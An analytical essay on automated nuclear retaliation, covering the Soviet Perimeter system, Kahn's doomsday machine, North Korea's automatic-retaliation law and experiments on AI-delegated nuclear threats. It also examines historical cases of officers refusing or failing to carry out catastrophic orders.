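Hirohito and Saddam each still had a position to save, and both stopped short of the worst they could have done. Hitler had no position left to save, and he alone of the three ordered the destruction of what his own people needed to live. This supports the suspicion that some rulers stop valuing other people's survival once they have given up on their own. It also fits the idea that a ruler's wish to survive restrains him only while holding back could still save him.

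Three cases can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. The men differed in character as well as in their prospects, and Hitler had talked about letting the Germans perish years before he faced defeat. Many other rulers who lost everything fled, as Idi Amin did. Advisers also mattered, most obviously in Tokyo, as did the number of people whose cooperation each ruler needed. Hitler could dictate a decree in an afternoon, but carrying it out required people with explosives at every bridge, mine and power station in Germany.

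None of the three had a weapon that could end civilization. Tabun or anthrax might have killed many people, but only where troops could deliver it. Speer told the court that German scientists had been one or two years away from results in atomic research, and most historians think they were further away. If Hitler had possessed a large nuclear arsenal in April 1945, his decree suggests that concern for the German people would not have stopped him from using it. The best reason to doubt that he would have used it is that he left his nerve agents in storage.

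## Why build a system that retaliates after the leaders are dead?

Retaliation cannot help a ruler who has died in a surprise nuclear attack, and it does little for those of his people who are still alive. If an enemy expects the survivors to hold their fire for this reason, it may think that attacking the capital is safe. To deter such a decapitation strike, a ruler has to arrange the retaliation in advance and convince the enemy that it would go ahead even if he were killed.

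The system deters only an enemy that wants to survive, but it need not be very reliable. With the earlier values of 1 for winning and 9 for disaster, an attacker can expect to lose more than it gains once the chance of retaliation passes 10 per cent.

A government can prepare to retaliate without its leaders by giving people advance authority to launch, as Eisenhower did, or by building equipment that needs little human help. The United States relied mostly on people. According to Thompson's *Wired* article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), it kept an aircraft in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1990. The crew could order missile launches if the command posts on the ground were gone, and the United States told the Soviet Union so. American engineers also built rockets that could broadcast launch orders and sensors that could detect nuclear explosions, but the government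 never combined them into a single system, because it feared an accident.

### Herman Kahn's doomsday machine

In February 1950, the atomic scientist Leo Szilard described on American radio an early version of the doomsday machine, a set of hydrogen bombs that could cover the world in radioactive dust and end human life. He asked who would want to kill everybody on earth. One possibility was a government close to military defeat, which could halt an invasion by threatening to set the bombs off.

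In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* (extracted in Air Force Magazine as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, 2014), the RAND strategist Herman Kahn supposed that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Engineers would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that received signals from hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set the device off. Coding errors aside, Kahn wrote, this looked like the ideal way to deter a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would automatically kill himself and his whole population.

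Kahn then imagined using the machine to deter lesser acts. The United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, listing everything it must not do, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviet government would rush to build its own machine and publish its own code. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine, so the two codes would conflict from the start.

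According to a paper from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped to found, he thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. His machine has most of these qualities. It is terrifying, nobody can call it off, and it would have cost a fraction of one year's American defence budget. But it fails badly on control, because if deterrence broke down, it would kill too many people and nobody could intervene. Kahn did not think giving leaders a switch would solve the problem, because he believed no country would spend billions to hand a few individuals the power of life and death over the world.

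Kahn had once been wary of discussing the doomsday machine in case some colonel drew up a formal requirement for one, but everybody he spoke to rejected the idea. He thought most decision-makers would sooner come close to surrender, or run a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one. Moral and political objections aside, he expected neither superpower to build one mainly because both had too much to lose. That argument does not apply to a ruler who expects to lose everything anyway, since he has much less reason to refuse the machine.

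Kahn also described a "Homicide Pact Machine", in which each side automatically destroys the other if deterrence fails. He observed that practical men found this less objectionable than a doomsday machine, because the enemy's weapons would kill them instead of their own. He considered the idea dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. Perimeter is closer to this pact than to a doomsday machine, since it is meant to fire missiles at an enemy, not to kill everyone.

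The distinction holds only if a nuclear war would leave much of the world alive. Ellsberg recalls that Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, told him in 1982 that such weapons could not possibly kill more than a quarter of the earth's population. The disputed estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is over 5 billion deaths, well over half of the people alive today.

### How Perimeter works

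Soviet leaders liked the idea of automatic retaliation long before they could build it. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, Khrushchev said in 1959 that "our rockets will fire automatically", when the Soviet Union had no intercontinental missile in service. The essay draws heavily on *The Dead Hand* (2009) by the American journalist David Hoffman. By that account, work on Perimeter began in 1974.

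Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from former Soviet officers and engineers. Thompson's main source was Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had served for thirty years in the missile forces and the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, and had helped to build Perimeter. By his account the system works like this:

1. In a crisis, a high official switches it on. Until then it is largely dormant.
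2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor the country for signs of a nuclear explosion.
3. If the sensors indicate one, the equipment checks for a working link to the war room of the General Staff. If a link still works, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because officials who can order a counterattack are presumably alive.
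4. If every link is dead, authority to launch passes at once to the people on duty in a deep bunker, outside the normal chain of command. One of them might be a minister whom the government sent there during the crisis, or a junior officer of 25.
5. If they decide to launch, command rockets leave their hardened silos first and broadcast coded orders to whatever Soviet missiles have survived.

Bruce Blair, a former American missile-launch officer who became a researcher at the Brookings Institution, had revealed the system in October 1993. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a New York Times article, he wrote that the General Staff activates Perimeter by sending a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The command rockets stand as far as 600 miles from the station. They fly for about half an hour, passing over all the missile fields and transmitting the order to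 fire directly to the missiles. Even the truck-mounted missiles would then fire without any action by local crews. In 1985 the Soviet Union had 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, with more than 6,400 warheads.

The system had its first operational test on 13 November 1984, according to *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009). From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the Soviet General Staff sent a message to a radio station near Moscow, which transmitted a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order to a large missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo about forty minutes after the rocket's launch and flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula in the Far East. American intelligence watched the test without realising what it was.

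Sources differ by a few months on when the system entered service. Blair put it in 1984, in a 2003 article that Slate quotes. Thompson puts it in 1985, and a book review that Slate also quotes gives January 1985. Some writers may be counting from the test and others from the start of regular duty.

The location of the bunker is less clear. Beudot writes that in 1985 three officers staffed a spherical shelter deep beneath the Ural Mountains. Blair identified the Urals site as Kosvinsky, a command post inside a granite mountain with a very low frequency radio that could reach distant forces during a nuclear war. But he wrote in 2003 that Kosvinsky had opened only recently, so the original crews probably worked somewhere else.

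### Does a human being decide?

Blair wrote in a 1993 article that a small team has to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest of the apparatus is "totally automated". Readers could easily conclude that a machine would decide to destroy the United States. A New York Times story, reprinted in the Roanoke Times (1993), reported that this would be the first known case of a machine "readied to press the button". Some American intelligence officials doubted that the system existed. Robert Gates, CIA director until that January, said his instinct was that the Soviets "wouldn't do that", but that they had done other things people had thought they wouldn't.

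Ten years later Blair called the retaliation "semi-automatic" and distinguished Perimeter from a device beyond human control. Both of his descriptions put people in the bunker, but the first makes them sound like technicians following a procedure, while the second gives them a choice. Yarynich insisted that they had a choice. He told Thompson that if there have been explosions and all communications are broken, the people in the bunker "can – I would like to underline can – launch". He also said that Soviet designers had proposed several systems before 1985 that needed no human, and that the high command had rejected them all.

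Interviews that an American contractor conducted for the Pentagon support him in part. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes a September 1993 conversation with Viktor Surikov, who had built and tested missile systems for over thirty years. Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed a trigger that would launch the command rockets automatically if seismic, light and radiation sensors detected an attack and the leadership was dead or out of reach. The head of his institute and the Communist Party official in charge of the arms industry approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff from September 1984, then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized".

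Other witnesses contradict each other. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But several interviewees said the automatic trigger had gone into service, for use only in crises. Korobushin had told Hines about the system months before Surikov named Korobushin as the man who had it stopped. Smith thinks the interviews suggest that Perimeter may have needed no human approval.

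Most likely, engineers designed a fully automatic version, the high command rejected it, and a version with a crew went into service around the same time. Yarynich was proud of Perimeter and had a reason to make it sound safe. Surikov had no such reason, because the rejected design was his own, although his testimony survives only in the interviewer's notes. Witnesses who said an automatic system had entered service may have meant the sensors and command rockets, which worked largely by themselves once someone switched the system on.

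If so, the soldiers in charge of the Soviet arsenal reached much the same conclusion as Kahn. They wanted retaliation to be nearly certain, but unlike civilians in the arms industry, they would not give up the last human decision to get it.

It is hard to say how much of a safeguard the crew's final decision provides. Hoffman, in Beudot's summary, thought that a well-drilled crew would naturally push the button once the short checklist was complete. Yarynich hoped that they might refuse, because there would be no point in launching if half the globe was already gone. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in September 1983, had good reason to distrust his computer, but a Perimeter crew would be responding to real explosions and would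 have no one left to call.

### The case that Perimeter prevented mistakes

Yarynich claimed that the system made nuclear war less likely because it removed the need to hurry. The United States began installing Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, and Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack and the first explosions. Leaders would have that long to decide whether to launch on warning, which meant firing their own missiles before the enemy destroyed them. But radar can fail, and operators have mistaken flocks of geese for missiles. With Perimeter, leaders could switch the system on and wait to see whether the alarm was false, because a real attack would still bring retaliation. An explosion on one's own territory is also much easier to confirm than a distant launch.

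The argument can be put as a formula. Let V be what a leader thinks he would lose if a real attack went unanswered, and W what he would lose by starting a nuclear war by mistake. Let s be the chance that Perimeter would retaliate even if he waited. He prefers to launch at once only if the probability that the warning is real is greater than:

W / [(1 − s) × V + W]

If V and W are equal and there is no Perimeter, he launches as soon as he thinks the warning is more likely to be true than false. If Perimeter has a 90 per cent chance of working, he launches only when he is more than 91 per cent sure that the warning is true.

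A leader who cared only about his own life would put V at zero. Launching on warning can't save him from missiles already on their way. If the warning is false, launching will probably get him killed, so he should always wait. Launch on warning makes sense only to someone who wants revenge, feels a duty to retaliate, or wants to keep a promise that deterrence depends on. Perimeter was useful for restraining people with these motives. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", because they would know that revenge would come whatever happened.

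Some of the evidence fits this account. Surikov told Hines that the basic Soviet plan had been to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders did not believe that their missiles and communications could survive an attack well enough to respond effectively. A system that made retaliation more dependable would have weakened that argument for striking first. Burr and Savranskaya describe a longer effort to make retaliation more dependable, with harder silos, better warning and command rockets, after political leaders came to understand how dangerous a nuclear war would be. Other former officials denied that pre-emption was ever official doctrine, and the leadership is said to have renounced the option in 1980, so Surikov may have overstated how close the Soviet Union was to striking first.

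The physicist Frank von Hippel, who worked with Blair, says in Princeton University's *Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture* (2023) that Perimeter is less of a hair trigger than the American readiness to launch on warning, because it requires nuclear explosions inside Russia. He is right about Perimeter itself, but Russia also kept the option of launching on warning, so Perimeter did not replace the hair trigger. Whether it made Soviet leaders more patient depends on how much they trusted it, and nobody has produced a record of a leader who waited because of it.

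### The case that Perimeter added danger

Perimeter may also have made retaliation more likely by taking the decision away from Leonid Brezhnev, who didn't want to make it. During a command exercise in 1972, officers told him that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. According to a general who was there, Brezhnev trembled when they asked him to push a button, and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. Some of his successors were so ill that their ability to decide anything was in doubt. Yarynich told Thompson approvingly that Perimeter removed "unique responsibility" from politicians and generals.

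Leaving retaliation to soldiers in a bunker instead of a frightened old man strengthens deterrence, but it may make another hundred million deaths more likely if deterrence fails. The leader might have decided not to retaliate, while the soldiers have less authority to make that choice and more training against it.

Accidents are harder to judge. Thompson suggested to Yarynich that a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut might together trigger a false signal of war. Yarynich dismissed this because a person would still have to decide. If three things must go wrong, each with a chance of one in a hundred, the combined risk is higher than one in a million because they are not independent. Officials switch Perimeter on in a crisis, which is also when a nuclear weapon is most likely to go off through error or without authority. A single bomb on Moscow could set off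 the sensors and cut the links to the General Staff at once. Slate raised the possibility of a terrorist bomb, though the system would also have to be on at the time.

The crew in the bunker would know that a nuclear explosion had occurred and that they had lost contact with Moscow. They might not know who was responsible or whether the attack was over. A living leader could telephone Washington, hear that a missile had been launched by accident, and decide not to retaliate. The crew's main choice would be whether to order a general attack, and if they did, no Soviet leader would be left to negotiate an end to the war. Blair wrote in 1993 that the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis.

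Perimeter probably made a mistaken launch less likely while the leaders were alive and unsure whether an attack was real, by letting them wait, but made an all-out response more likely once they were dead. It was safer than launching on warning every time, but more dangerous than accepting that a destroyed government might not retaliate.

### Why keep it secret?

In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it when a rogue American general sends his bombers to attack. Strangelove points out that the machine is useless if nobody knows about it. A secret system cannot change an attacker's estimate of the risk, so it can only retaliate after an attack has happened.

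The Soviet government nonetheless hid Perimeter even from its own civilian arms negotiators. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson he had never heard of it. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, said he hoped to God the Soviets had been "more sensible than that".

Soviet officials may have kept Perimeter secret because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov suggested another reason. They said the system was mainly meant to calm Soviet generals who wanted to launch first, in which case only the generals had to know about it. That would explain the secrecy, but both men said it long afterwards, and the Soviet military kept so much secret that its silence about Perimeter needs no special explanation. Even if the main purpose was to calm the generals, telling the Americans about the system would have deterred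 them as well. Yarynich wanted Russia to talk about Perimeter to deter future enemies.

Publicity alone would not have made the threat fully effective, because an enemy would also have had to believe that the system was switched on, that it would survive the attack, and that the crew would obey.

### What Russian officials say now

General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in December 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He described it as a way to send launch orders to missiles that other signals could not reach, and said nothing about sensors or automatic decisions. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said in 2018 that the system still worked and that engineers had improved it, but warned that few missiles might be left for it to launch after an American first strike.

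Neither statement shows what Perimeter can do today. A general has an interest in telling potential enemies that retaliation is certain. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, called Perimeter "just another cog in the machine" in 2009, which fits Karakayev's description of it as a backup communications system.

Former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev used the system's reputation in an argument with Trump in the summer of 2025. Trump had shortened his deadline for Russia to end the war in Ukraine, and Medvedev called each new ultimatum a step towards war with the United States. After Trump told him to watch his words, Medvedev wrote on 31 July that Trump should remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, and joked that it did not exist. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions" in case such statements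 were more than words. He did not say whether they carried nuclear weapons, and nobody outside the government could confirm that they had moved.

Medvedev's remark was an allusion on Perkovich's scale, and Trump's response was a gesture, if the submarines actually moved. The Kremlin's spokesman played the episode down, saying that American submarines are always on patrol and that everyone should be careful with nuclear language. The exchange had little to do with retaliation after a decapitation strike, since Medvedev was using Perimeter's name because it is famous and frightening.

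### North Korea's law on automatic retaliation

Kim Jong Un has made his threat of automatic retaliation public, as Strangelove recommended. On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law, published by state media, that gives Kim sole command of the country's nuclear weapons. If an attack endangers the system for commanding them, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" against the attackers and their leaders, under a plan decided in advance.

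Kim was concerned about an attack aimed at killing him. South Korea has long said that it would strike the North's leaders with conventional missiles and special forces if war came, and a small country with one indispensable ruler is an obvious target for such an attack. The killing of Iran's supreme leader in February 2026 can only have strengthened Kim's belief that he needs a law providing for retaliation if he is killed.

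The North Korean threat has a much lower threshold than Perimeter. The Soviet system launches only after nuclear explosions, while North Korea's law requires only danger to the command system. Another article of the law allows nuclear use if Kim's government judges that an attack on the leadership is close, even a non-nuclear one. Lieber and Press worry about attacks on command posts, which an American commander might consider ordinary opening strikes in a war with North Korea, but which could trigger nuclear war under the law.

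Nobody has shown that North Korea has sensors or computers that could launch a missile on their own. "Automatically" may mean only that officers have standing orders to fire if they lose contact with Kim. Such orders are risky for a dictator, because officers who can launch without him could also disobey or threaten him. But if he keeps control to himself, a decapitation strike may succeed. A machine would let him threaten revenge without trusting anyone to carry it out.

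### Are automated threats more believable?

The systems described so far are meant to avenge an attack, but a government could also use automation to get its way in a war it had started. Its leader would announce that a computer will launch nuclear weapons if the enemy intervenes, which resembles leaving a car across the road in Schelling's version of Chicken. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that the irrationality of using nuclear weapons won't stop a computer from launching them unless somebody has programmed it to take that into account.

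The two political scientists tested the idea in three experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version he keeps control of the launch, and in the other an artificial intelligence system will launch the weapon if Russian early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

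In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two versions, assigned at random. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed Putin's line about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent of the other group. They also put the risk that Russia would launch by mistake 13 points higher.

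In February 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people and removed the sentences stating that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament each read both versions in random order. Their support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower under the automated threat. But they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, and they did not think accidents were more likely under automation.

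| Experiment | Threat more believable? | People more willing to back down? | Accidents seen as more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Yes | No clear effect | Yes |
| 117 MPs | No clear effect | Yes | No clear effect |

The theory was that automation makes a threat more believable and that people back down for this reason. Only the first experiment shows both effects. The MPs backed down more often when the threat was automated, even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Either could be true, but the researchers thought of these explanations after seeing the result. Asking each MP about both versions may also have encouraged the MPs to look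 for a difference.

In a real crisis, it would also be much harder to know whether the computer was really in control. Intelligence agencies would rarely be certain that an adversary had switched such a system on and could not switch it off, and a leader who had secretly kept an override would make the same claims. The experiments therefore show roughly how people might react to an automated threat they had good reason to believe. That is still worrying, because the person making the threat benefits within days. The researchers had expected automated threats to harm Russia later, by making Britons more supportive of military spending and more opposed to nuclear disarmament. The first experiment found no clear sign of either, perhaps because any nuclear threat had already alarmed people so much.

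People can want to automate retaliation without having an aggressive plan. In war games run by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, players who feared losing contact with their forces surprisingly often wanted to hand the launch decision to algorithms, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. They rarely said how such a system would work, and the games were short and stressful. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter an attack on Washington.

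American policy favours human control instead. The defence law for the 2025 fiscal year calls for keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions, and in late 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear war, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Britain and France have also publicly committed to human control. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Russia has not.

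## Who has refused or failed to carry out catastrophic orders?

Governments that promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons assume, among other things, that a person might refuse an order a machine would carry out. People who share this hope usually cite four stories. Each has some basis in fact, but in none of them did a subordinate refuse a ruler's order to cause a catastrophe that he could actually have caused. In these stories, a Soviet officer talks his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo, another Soviet officer dismisses a false warning of an American attack, a German general defies Hitler and spares Paris, and an American defense secretary arranges to intercept President Nixon's orders.

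### The torpedo on submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, the day Soviet troops shot down a U-2 over Cuba, American warships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59. Its crew had heard nothing from Moscow for two days and knew that war might have begun. The air was unbearably hot and the batteries were almost flat. The Americans were dropping practice depth charges, which the crew could hardly tell from real ones.

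The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on board. As Peace News retells it, Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, refused to consent and persuaded Savitsky to surface.

Other officers describe a second dangerous moment, after B-59 surfaced that night. In an account published by the National Security Archive in 2022, Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, says American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above B-59, shining searchlights and firing cannon past it. Savitsky thought they were attacking, and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. But the signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still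 on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down.

In Ketov's version, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59, remembered Savitsky giving the order in the control room and Arkhipov shouting down to stop the preparations.

Ketov was not on board, and Orlov and Leonenko did not see what happened on the tower. Savitsky died before the story came out. Arkhipov's only known public statement about the incident is a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, the year before he died. He was angry with the journalist who had revealed it, and he said nothing about his own part in it. He said that a captain in Savitsky's place might have dived by instinct and never learned that the aircraft had been firing beside him, not at him. A report that the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962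 omits the incident.

Savitsky very probably called for the torpedo, and Arkhipov very probably stopped him. Other naval officers' silence is weak evidence against this, because they had good reason to hide a near-disaster. However, the dramatic words and the formal refusal come mostly from Orlov's recollection forty years later.

According to The National Interest's *Exposed*, the approval of two officers would normally have been enough to fire B-59's torpedo, and Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, had a say only because he happened to be travelling on that submarine.

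Khrushchev had given no order to fire and would have been horrified by one, so Arkhipov was not disobeying him. But Khrushchev had no way of reaching the submarine's captain, so someone on board had to restrain him. Arkhipov used his freedom to act without Moscow to prevent an attack, but officers in Cuba used the same freedom to shoot down the U-2. American pilots could also act without their capital. The National Security Archive notes that the fighters that took off to protect the other U-2, which had strayed over Siberia, carried nuclear air-to-air missiles.

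### Petrov's false alarm

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov suspected an error and told his superiors that the alarm was false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* repeats the popular claim that the incident nearly led to nuclear war.

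Nobody ordered Petrov to launch missiles, and he controlled none. The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, so he could not have kept it from his superiors. At least three higher command centres, the last at the General Staff, would have assessed the warning before anyone acted on it.

If all of them had believed the alarm, the General Staff could have issued a preliminary command, which Chatham House says would have made the forces ready to receive a launch order. Soviet forces in 1983 were mostly organised to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before firing, and a false alarm would have produced none. Yarynich's case for Perimeter suggests that some Soviet commanders might have wanted to fire sooner, so it isn't certain that they would have waited. Still, a launch would have been unlikely even if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

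He still deserves credit. The system's designers were proud that a computer made the assessment, and contradicting it took courage. He also had no way of knowing what his superiors would do if he said the missiles were real.

### Choltitz and the order to destroy Paris

Unlike Arkhipov and Petrov, General Dietrich von Choltitz received a destructive order from a ruler. On 23 August 1944, with Allied troops approaching, Hitler told his commanders to hold Paris and prepare the bridges over the Seine for demolition. Literary Hub's *On Hitler's Last Desperate Plan to Destroy Paris*, an extract from a book by Jean Edward Smith, quotes his order that the city not fall into enemy hands "except as a field of ruins". Choltitz surrendered on 25 August with Paris almost intact. In a 1951 memoir, he said he disobeyed because he knew Hitler was crazy.

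Historians of the liberation are scathing about the claim that Choltitz saved Paris. Lionel Dardenne, a curator at a museum of the French Resistance, says in The Local's *Nazi general didn't save Paris* (2014) that Choltitz lacked the men, materials and aircraft to destroy the city. He also doubts that Choltitz was sentimental about cities, since Choltitz had taken part in destroying Rotterdam and Sevastopol. The British historian Matthew Cobb cites a post-liberation report that found stocks of explosives around Paris but only two places the Germans had mined, a telephone exchange and the bridge at Saint-Cloud. They had set off neither charge. Cobb thinks the order to destroy the city was rhetoric meant to stiffen the troops and delay the Allies, and says he cannot tell what Choltitz would have done with enough explosives.

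Even Choltitz's own account, as Smith retells it, is less heroic than the legend. He said that the order might have been worth considering four days earlier, but that he now had no troops able to face tank divisions. So he objected partly because destroying Paris had become militarily pointless.

Choltitz's superior, Field Marshal Walther Model, had already decided to form a new line east of Paris, and he told Hitler's headquarters that he knew what he was doing. When the air force commander in France telephoned about bombing the city at night, Choltitz answered that he would have to withdraw his troops first and that the air force would bear the responsibility. The air force did not bomb the city on those terms. Choltitz is the source for most of these conversations, so they may flatter him, but several senior officers clearly let the order lapse.

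Like the officials who obstructed the Nero Decree, these men expected to outlive the regime. Choltitz could hope to go home after time in a prison camp, as he eventually did, while Hitler had nothing to gain from surrender. A cornered ruler's subordinates often have a better chance of surviving defeat than he does, so their wish to survive can restrain them when his no longer restrains him. Nuclear war might remove this difference, because the enemy's retaliation could kill the subordinates too, but that also gives them a reason to refuse to start one.

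### Nixon's defense secretaries

People around Richard Nixon had worried for months about his drinking and his state of mind before he resigned on 9 August 1974. Two weeks later, newspapers reported that his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, had taken precautions against irregular orders from the White House. In Time's version, Schlesinger or Henry Kissinger "reportedly" had to clear certain orders, especially nuclear ones.

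Schlesinger later described a broader and less dramatic instruction, which did not single out nuclear weapons. *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official history, quotes him recalling that he told the military not to carry out any White House order that bypassed him, and to send it to him instead. President Gerald Ford was furious when he learned that Schlesinger himself had given the story to reporters, and wrote that it was a stab in the back for the armed forces.

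History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that the story is false, because it came only from Schlesinger and no document supports it. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did send commanders a message on 8 August, but it only advised more vigilance. Two messages sent under Schlesinger's name the next day were routine expressions of loyalty to the new president.

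The historian Gil Troy counters that nobody would have left a paper trail for such an instruction. In *Who's Schlesinger now?*, Stephens summarizes both cases and repeats an anonymous chief's recollection that Brown told his colleagues, "I've just had the strangest conversation with the Secretary of Defense". The official history's closing chapter, *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, accepts that Schlesinger had a scheme to vet Nixon's orders.

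Schlesinger probably did say something of the kind to Brown. But nobody has shown that it reached the officers who would have handled a nuclear launch, or that they would have followed it. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes a Pentagon instruction under which the president is "the sole authority" for using American nuclear weapons. An officer who delayed a genuine launch order to consult Schlesinger would have been disobeying the one person entitled to give it. Nixon never sent an order that would have tested whether officers would do so.

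Melvin Laird, an earlier defense secretary, quietly tried to delay the secret nuclear alert that Nixon ordered in October 1969. He made excuses about exercises and readiness, hoping that the president would forget. An article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016) says that Nixon persisted, and that one of the B-52s carrying thermonuclear weapons came dangerously close to an accident.

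### Commanders who want more force, and crews trained to obey

People below the ruler can also push towards catastrophe. In October 1962 Kennedy held back the Joint Chiefs, who wanted to bomb Cuba and then invade it. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told the president that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. If the decision had been up to the Chiefs, the invasion would probably have gone ahead.

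Armed forces work hard to ensure that lower ranks carry out launch orders. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training in California as a missile launch officer. He recalled on Radiolab (2017) that his instructors told the class that each student would control more firepower than all the generals in history. After one lesson he asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he had assumed that there were checks to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

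The air force discharged him, although he had only asked a question that the training left unanswered and had not refused to launch. Launch codes let a crew check that an order is authentic, but not whether the president is drunk, deluded or acting unlawfully. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that the air force's reliability screening was supposed to weed out trainees who asked such questions.

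Steve Jonak, a former air force lieutenant, told the student newspaper The Kirkwood Call (2011) that at the start of his training course he signed a form promising "to the best of my knowledge" to launch a nuclear weapon on a valid presidential order. Trainees who would not sign had to find another career. The form at the end of the course left out that qualifier, and Jonak, who was about to graduate first in his class, felt uneasy enough to speak to an officer.

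Most of the people who reach the bunkers have therefore already decided that they would launch. Missile crews interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *'Peace Through Deterrence' in Underground Bunkers* were confident that they would do so if the president ordered it. They would also have very little time to reconsider. In a 1975 report released by the National Security Archive, RAND estimated that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision.

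Training crews this way may strengthen deterrence, because an enemy that expected American officers to argue about their orders might doubt that the United States would retaliate. But the same training applies whether the president is answering an attack or starting a war.

How often people refuse is hard to estimate, because refusals become books and films while obedience gets little attention. Arkhipov is well known to people interested in the subject, but few of them could name an officer who passed on a destructive order. There are almost no orders to use nuclear weapons to study, because a head of government has approved their use in only one war. The crews who flew to Hiroshima and Nagasaki in that war carried out their orders.

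### How many people does an order need?

Suppose five people must all cooperate to carry out an order, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all five cooperate is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so the order fails about 67 per cent of the time, even though each person is four times as likely to obey as to refuse.

In general, if n people each refuse with probability r, the chance of stopping the order is:

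1 − (1 − r)^n

The table compares people who refuse 20 per cent of the time with a group whose selection and training have reduced this to 2 per cent. Both figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| People the order needs | Chance of stopping it if each refuses 20% of the time | Chance of stopping it if each refuses 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 10% |
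| 20 | 99% | 33% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 87% |

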